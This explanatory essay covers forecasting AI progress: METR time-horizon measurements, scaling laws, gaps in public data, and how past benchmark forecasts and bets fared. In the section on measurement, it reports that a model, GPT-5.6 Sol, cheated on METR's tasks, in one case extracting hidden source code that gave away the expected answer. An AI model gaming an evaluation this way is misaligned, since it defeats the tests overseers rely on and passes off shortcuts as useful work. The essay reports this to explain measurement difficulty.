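To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve has no clear point at which it falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart. Within weeks of the expanded task suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

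Cheating made the next measurements even harder. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR could count such attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
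| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 18 months of progress if the doubling time is four months. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures is the best rule for measuring useful work, since a customer gets nothing from an answer obtained that way. But it may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut.

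METR fell back on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgment was sensible for a safety assessment, but a forecaster should not count it as new evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

The full title of METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential growth continued, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff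 found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend drawn through automatically scored tasks may therefore continue for years without being much evidence of how well models do work that needs judgment.

### Compute instead of the calendar

All of these trends use calendar time as their horizontal axis, but time does not itself cause progress. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is a more natural axis because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts. A scaling law is a formula that relates compute to performance.

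OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known early success. The company used this relation for the pass rate:

> −average of ln(pass rate) = α × compute⁻ᵏ

OpenAI estimated the constants α and *k* from the small models. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by how well small models did on them. The method has trouble with problems that small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Forecasters usually care most about such problems, which today's systems can't solve.

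A later review of existing data, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the relation between scale and score. Predictions therefore work best in narrow cases like OpenAI's, where the small models already succeed some of the time.

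The amount of capability that extra compute buys also varies. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation within three generations of Meta's Llama models:

> *C* = *k*·ln(compute) + *b*

The slope *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so ten times the compute raised capability by 0.28 to 0.46 units. Better training methods, which raise *b*, added roughly 0.3 units a year with compute held constant, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute a company would use in 2028 would still be uncertain by about a year's progress or more.

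Predicting a score on a new test without running any model on it is harder still. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks and asked it to predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored. On results from 2025, its predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, while always guessing the average score would have been off by 23. Seven doctoral students, who each judged 20 descriptions, were off by 19.6. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two similar tests would produce the higher score, so a description may help researchers choose a benchmark but is a weak basis for forecasting a date.

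### How little public data connects

To forecast horizons from training compute, a researcher needs both figures for the same systems. Costa set out to build such a forecast but ended up auditing the data. Of the 62 systems he selected, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. All 35 downloadable models had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Most of the 27 closed models had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Because companies choose what to disclose, the figures are not missing at random.

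Most of the evidence also comes from one source. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative records, such as benchmark results and field experiments, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These records share tasks, human completion times and methods of analysis, so a mistake in any of those could affect many points on the graph at once. Their fit to a smooth line is therefore much weaker confirmation of the trend than it appears.

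Costa also compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's old and new suites and found that the ratios between systems' horizons were larger on the new suite. The slope of new horizons against old on logarithmic scales was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model whose horizon was four times another's on the old suite would have one about 5.3 times as long on the new suite. A forecaster who joined old scores for early models to new scores for recent ones would mistake part of this increase for progress.

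The audit is a single-author preprint that covers a selected sample of systems. Its percentages do not describe all AI research, and companies may hold far better data in private. Seven systems are very few for estimating a slope, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31. His method also treats the old horizons as if they had no measurement error. But METR's own figures show the old models moving down and the new ones up, so there is little doubt about the direction of the change.

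### From a trend to a date

A forecaster who accepts the horizon trend can turn it into a date with one formula:

> months to wait = *T* × log₂(*g* × *H*\* / *H*₀)

*H*₀ is the horizon today, *H*\* is the threshold that counts as arrival, and *T* is the doubling time in months. The factor *g* adjusts for the gap between test tasks and real work. If *g* is 5, a model needs a 10-hour horizon on the test to do 2-hour jobs in an office.

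*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by Ajeya Cotra, describes a simple forecast of this kind, but with a fixed date instead of a fixed threshold. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Those numbers soon looked low, when Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours.

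The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate version of this reasoning, extending METR's trend to the point at which AI could take over coding in an AI company. It also allows growth to speed up as AI systems contribute to research, so its forecasts depend on assumptions about this feedback as well as on the measured doubling time. It published another update in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the group, implying that the group's estimate is 50% or more. thezvi also asks people who changed their minds whether they were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on Anthropic's graph.

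The sensitivity is easy to see in an example. It uses a doubling time of 4 months, the lower end of AI Futures' April range. The other inputs are not the group's own. The starting horizon is 40 hours in September 2026, in line with the report Faisal relays that Astra can finish tasks that take a person a work week. The threshold is 2,000 hours, about a year of work. Only the allowance for real work changes from row to row:

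| Allowance for real work (*g*) | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (test tasks are like real work) | 5.6 | July 2028 |
| 5 | 8.0 | May 2029 |
| 20 | 10.0 | January 2030 |

The date varies by a year and a half across the rows, although they all use the same benchmark data. With no allowance, changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moves the date by only about three months. Using the old seven-month doubling time would move it to December 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date in the last row moves 14 months earlier, to about November 2028. The data so far can't reliably distinguish that pattern from steady growth.

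OpenAI has published figures that help with *g*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve to the October figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 40 hours in the example is about 18 times that, so a 20-fold allowance is not excessive for this kind of work. Success also varied greatly by task, with agents completing 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

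The same rough calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, which implies a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon, though, grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and raised its 50% point much more than its 80% point. Both 80% figures lie well outside the range OpenAI measured, so they deserve little trust. But they agree with Naam's finding, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

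Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If he is right, a fixed allowance is too optimistic, because *g* will be larger by the time the test horizon reaches the threshold. But OpenAI's figures could instead reflect researchers giving their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make the success rate on "four-hour tasks" rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing successive models on the same set of real tasks.

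## How forecasts built on test scores have fared

Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show how well people predict test scores a year or more ahead. There is less evidence about how well they predict what AI will do outside a test.

### Early forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool the system, and Something Something v2 uses short videos of people doing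 things. These were the forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Forecasters had considered the scores that models reached on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised when forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025. Models reached about 50% three years early.

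The size of the MATH error was partly due to coincidence. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the question closed. If they had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters were still wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of that size. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, and scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

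Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of their error on MMLU but can't explain all of the surprise about MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

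Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, which GPT-4 set, fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his, although he estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

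The forecasting question on MATH did not allow calculators. Within about two months of the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3%, but it used a tool for running code. A forecaster who overlooked the calculator rule could have predicted the technology well and still missed by 15 points.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred:

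| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, but events rated at 25% should happen a quarter of the time, so the experts' three benchmark forecasts are not terrible. The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were especially poor. In the first round, they put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva reached around the time of the forecast. Some experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner.

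The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants were also not generally pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

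FRI also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

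### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes AI Digest's survey of 421 people, who predicted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert baseline gets 1. Cybench has tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. Most of the problems in FrontierMath were easier than those in its Tier 4.

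Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported much higher scores on two of the benchmarks. Epoch AI published the final results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
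| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The last column covers only the minority of respondents who gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the result, and an average of 81% did across the five benchmarks. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that benchmark may now be out of date.

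The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median forecast made before o3 was announced was so low that o3 beat it before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement were somewhat too optimistic. They may have relied too much on OpenAI's own figure for o3, since Epoch AI's best result for the model was only 18.7%.

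The organizers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the American government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%, so respondents started from an outdated score. Many respondents also thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was clearly too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained this, because earlier analyses had put the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%. But if the tasks that OpenAI's later audit faulted really are impossible, the highest score a model could fairly get is about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

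Most of the survey's respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

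The experts were off by about five years on the question as FRI wrote it, but this is weaker evidence about ability than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems in the test set, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. The question also counts the highest score even if later models do worse on new sets of problems, so one lucky result is enough to settle it.

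In a later survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months to go.

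The same panel's longer forecasts now look cautious. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will rise from 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 hours in less than six months. The experts also disagreed a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

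Some people who simply extended trends did well in 2026. They had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In July, FRI announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark of forecasting questions, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

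Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer margin is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals still beat every individual program. AI has therefore roughly matched the professionals on schedule but has not clearly surpassed them.

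### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group checked the scenario's numerical predictions in early 2026, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on them had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

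The 65% depends on how the authors combined their grades. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged the grades within each category first and then across categories. Averaging all 15 grades directly gives 75%, and the median grade is 84%.

The choice of evidence matters even more for individual predictions. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score the graders counted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of less than a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for the same model and 82% for a model released in late September, and calls the prediction "remarkably close". The higher scores probably come from set-ups that used more computing power.

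METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of AI Futures Project's central forecast, or 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group had originally published by mistake. Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, fell well behind the forecast, partly because the group had revised its starting estimate. METR's trial with experienced developers, published after the scenario, suggested that this estimate had been too high. AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to its original estimate for early 2025. Because the low grade partly reflects this correction, it should not be read as a sign that progress stalled.

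### The Metaculus date for "weakly general AI"

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote one of the most widely cited questions about AI. The name suggests a judgment about general intelligence, but the question has a precise definition. The earlier wording in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to do all of the following:

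- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

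The system must also be able to explain its answers and describe what it sees in the game, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the question.

The SAT requirement was meant to test ability, and GPT-4 reached the necessary score in 2023. It scored 700 in SAT mathematics, while the 75th percentile in 2016 was about 600. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is now the harder condition to meet. The training data of a model trained on much of the web very likely includes more than ten, and companies rarely disclose enough for anyone to check. A developer could build a system that meets the limit, but has little commercial reason to.

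At one point the forecasters' median date was 18 October 2025, as *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* records. It later moved back and forth:

| When forecasters gave the date | Median date |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

The last figure comes from Metaculus's list of questions. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date moved later by 16 months, even though models improved rapidly.

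Much of this shift would have happened without any bad news about AI. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. When the first date passed without such a system, the 25% chance of an earlier arrival was ruled out. The new median should then split the remaining 75% in half, which puts it at the date that originally had a probability of 62.5%. That probability is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date should fall roughly halfway between April 2027 and June 2030. This gives November 2028, close to where the forecast ended up.

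The old date of October 2025 was too early. But even good forecasters should expect events to happen after their median dates half the time, so one such miss is weak evidence about whether they are biased. It is even weaker evidence about model ability when what is missing may be a demonstration that nobody wants to give.

### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions by June 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out and often mixed up the parts of a picture. Vitor thought solving this would require something like a real understanding of the world.

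They agreed on five prompts, and a model would make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven holding a key. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The best model at the time could not do this for any of the prompts.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, because he thought Google's Imagen had got three of the prompts right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge evaluates AI output, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only one. In a picture of a llama with a bell on its tail, the bell looked more like a globe, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim.

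Prediction market users had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023, but when Chen's team judged newer images in January 2024, it accepted two. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled in Alexander's favour.

Alexander won the bet, but such problems took much longer to disappear than the "few months" of research he had originally expected. His early claim also shows the danger of judging your own forecast. The rules made judging harder because they required only one good picture in ten. A model that draws a scene correctly 7% of the time has about an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts, so early successes could have been luck. The 2025 model was much more dependable, though it still failed on a longer prompt that Alexander wrote after winning.

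### Test scores and real-world effects

People often say that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate their practical effects. The best support for this comes from the Metaculus AI progress tournament, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

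Prieto worked out where each result fell in the range forecasters had predicted. If forecasters are unbiased, results should fall evenly across that range. They did across the tournament as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters always underestimate progress. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, although this could have been chance.

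Some of those measures have little to do with the effects of AI. Prieto points out that one set of questions covered the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover little of the period when AI has been widely used.

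More recent forecasts don't follow the pattern as neatly. The first and last rows below come from the AI Digest survey and the middle two from *AI 2027*:

| Real-world measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Leading AI company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
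| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though most of them expected very fast progress. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure, a worse result than on any of the five benchmarks. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the two largest companies were already earning $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the higher starting figure, tripling would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion.

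Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk. These forecasts are partly about company policy, so their accuracy is an uncertain guide to how well people predict harm.

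In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the list included benchmark scores, a robot that could handle dishes about as fast as a person, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles. Models passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but the two physical ones were still unmet. Barnett later admitted he had not noticed that existing trends already suggested he would lose. His separate bet with Bryan Caplan, about an exam, raises the question of how much one result should change a forecast.

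The laboratory trial described earlier was also much less successful than forecasters had expected. Unlike revenue, though, dishes, driving and cell cultures all involve physical work. Paying for a chatbot takes a customer a few minutes, so revenue can rise quickly even if the chatbot does only part of a job. No single "real-world" correction would therefore suit forecasts of both revenue and robots, and a forecaster needs to consider what has to happen between a better model and the effect in question.

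### Few independent results

Apart from Prieto's tournament, most of this evidence comes from little more than a dozen benchmarks and competitions. Many of the early forecasting errors involve MATH and MMLU because Hypermind, Metaculus and FRI all used them. Minerva's results alone surprised forecasters in more than one contest, and later reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming at the same time. Counting every result separately therefore exaggerates how often forecasters have been wrong.

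Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a correlated set is worth. If *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average error is about as informative as that of

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, Prieto's 69 questions would be worth about nine. His tests treat the questions as independent, so the differences he found between subjects are less certain than they appear.

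The superforecasters' four AI forecasts show how much correlation between outcomes can matter. If the outcomes were independent, their probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, if a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad would almost certainly come with high scores on the other tests. The superforecasters were too cautious either way, but the first figure would be evidence that their whole method had failed, while the second could result from one mistaken belief about language models.

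We also can't infer much from accuracy on these questions about who will be right in the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. Its next group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.

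## How far a new result should move a forecast

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would be able to earn A's on most of his exams by early 2029. Within three months he had changed his mind and expected to lose, mainly because of one exam score. He explained his reasoning at each stage, so the bet is a good case for working out how much a single result should count.

### The bet between Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett

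*ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* describes how Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, tried ChatGPT on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. His friends had been raving about it, and the economist Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan expected it to earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat relevant slogans without understanding much. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, which strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts were showing people only its best answers.

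Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, was surprised that Caplan found a D disappointing. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett points out that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't write a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He was comparing ChatGPT with earlier software, while Caplan was comparing it with what his friends had promised.

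In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) defended his side of the bet with a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. One reader replied that someone who always relied on this base rate would usually be right but would never recognize an important technology early.

The two men agreed on these terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
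- The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as he would a student.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace it with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four, the bet is off.

These are good terms for a forecast because they set a deadline and a threshold, and because recent exams are less likely to have appeared in training data. The main weakness is that Caplan grades the exams knowing which answers came from the AI and how much money depends on the grades.

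When GPT-4 came out in March, Collin Gray, one of Caplan's readers, gave it the same midterm. Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and gave it 66. Both scores were above 60, the minimum for an A, but GPT-4 gave opposite answers to a question about credit markets in the two runs. Caplan gave its answer on the minimum wage 17 out of 20 in one run, and Barnett gave its answer in the other run 8.

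Caplan first suspected contamination because he had published the questions and his suggested answers on his blog. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *On overexcitable children* that the data ended before the exam became public. Caplan then tried GPT-4 on the midterm for a new course on public policy, for which he had never written an exam. Caplan (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it earned 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

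Some readers objected that the grading rewarded Caplan's political views. GPT-4 lost five of 15 marks on a question about universal basic income, partly because it did not mention that an experiment might convince supporters that the policy was misguided. If the readers are right, the exam partly measures agreement with Caplan. That matters for a claim about AI's ability in economics, but much less for the bet, which is about the grades Caplan gives.

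Caplan had changed his forecast before the fresh exam. According to Bet On It, he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. An AI with an independent 50% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five A's out of six 11% of the time (7/64). After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his chance of winning the bet at 10–15%, which is roughly what it would be if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

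GPT-4's results had not decided the bet, because it had taken only two exams. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer nevertheless told Caplan that an AI had already earned A's on five of his six exams. But Barnett wrote that he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement since, so the bet remains open until January 2029. In early 2025, users of the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a list of related questions on the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

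Other professors got less dramatic results in spring 2023. GPT-4 more than doubled ChatGPT's score on Caplan's midterm, but *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) found that GPT-4 would have earned only about 17% more points than GPT-3.5 on a university algorithms exam. Landsburg gave GPT-4 just 4 out of 90 on his economics questions, and readers commenting on *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) pointed out the contrast with Caplan's result. A forecaster who had seen only Caplan's exams would have overestimated GPT-4's improvement on exams in general.

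### Updating by likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. To update a forecast, multiply the odds by this ratio:

> new odds = old odds × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is making fast progress on university exams and an 80% chance that progress is slow, so the odds of fast progress are 1 to 4. A new model then gets an A on a difficult exam. The forecaster thinks this had a 30% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%.

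Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the exam was in the training data, and that a contaminated exam produces an A half the time whether progress is fast or slow. The two probabilities become:

> P(A if fast) = 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.36
>
> P(A if slow) = 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.171

The likelihood ratio drops to 2.1, and the forecast rises only to 34%. Contamination matters this much because, if progress is slow, an A is much more likely on a contaminated exam than on a clean one. After seeing the A, the forecaster should also raise the probability that the exam was contaminated from 30% to 72%.

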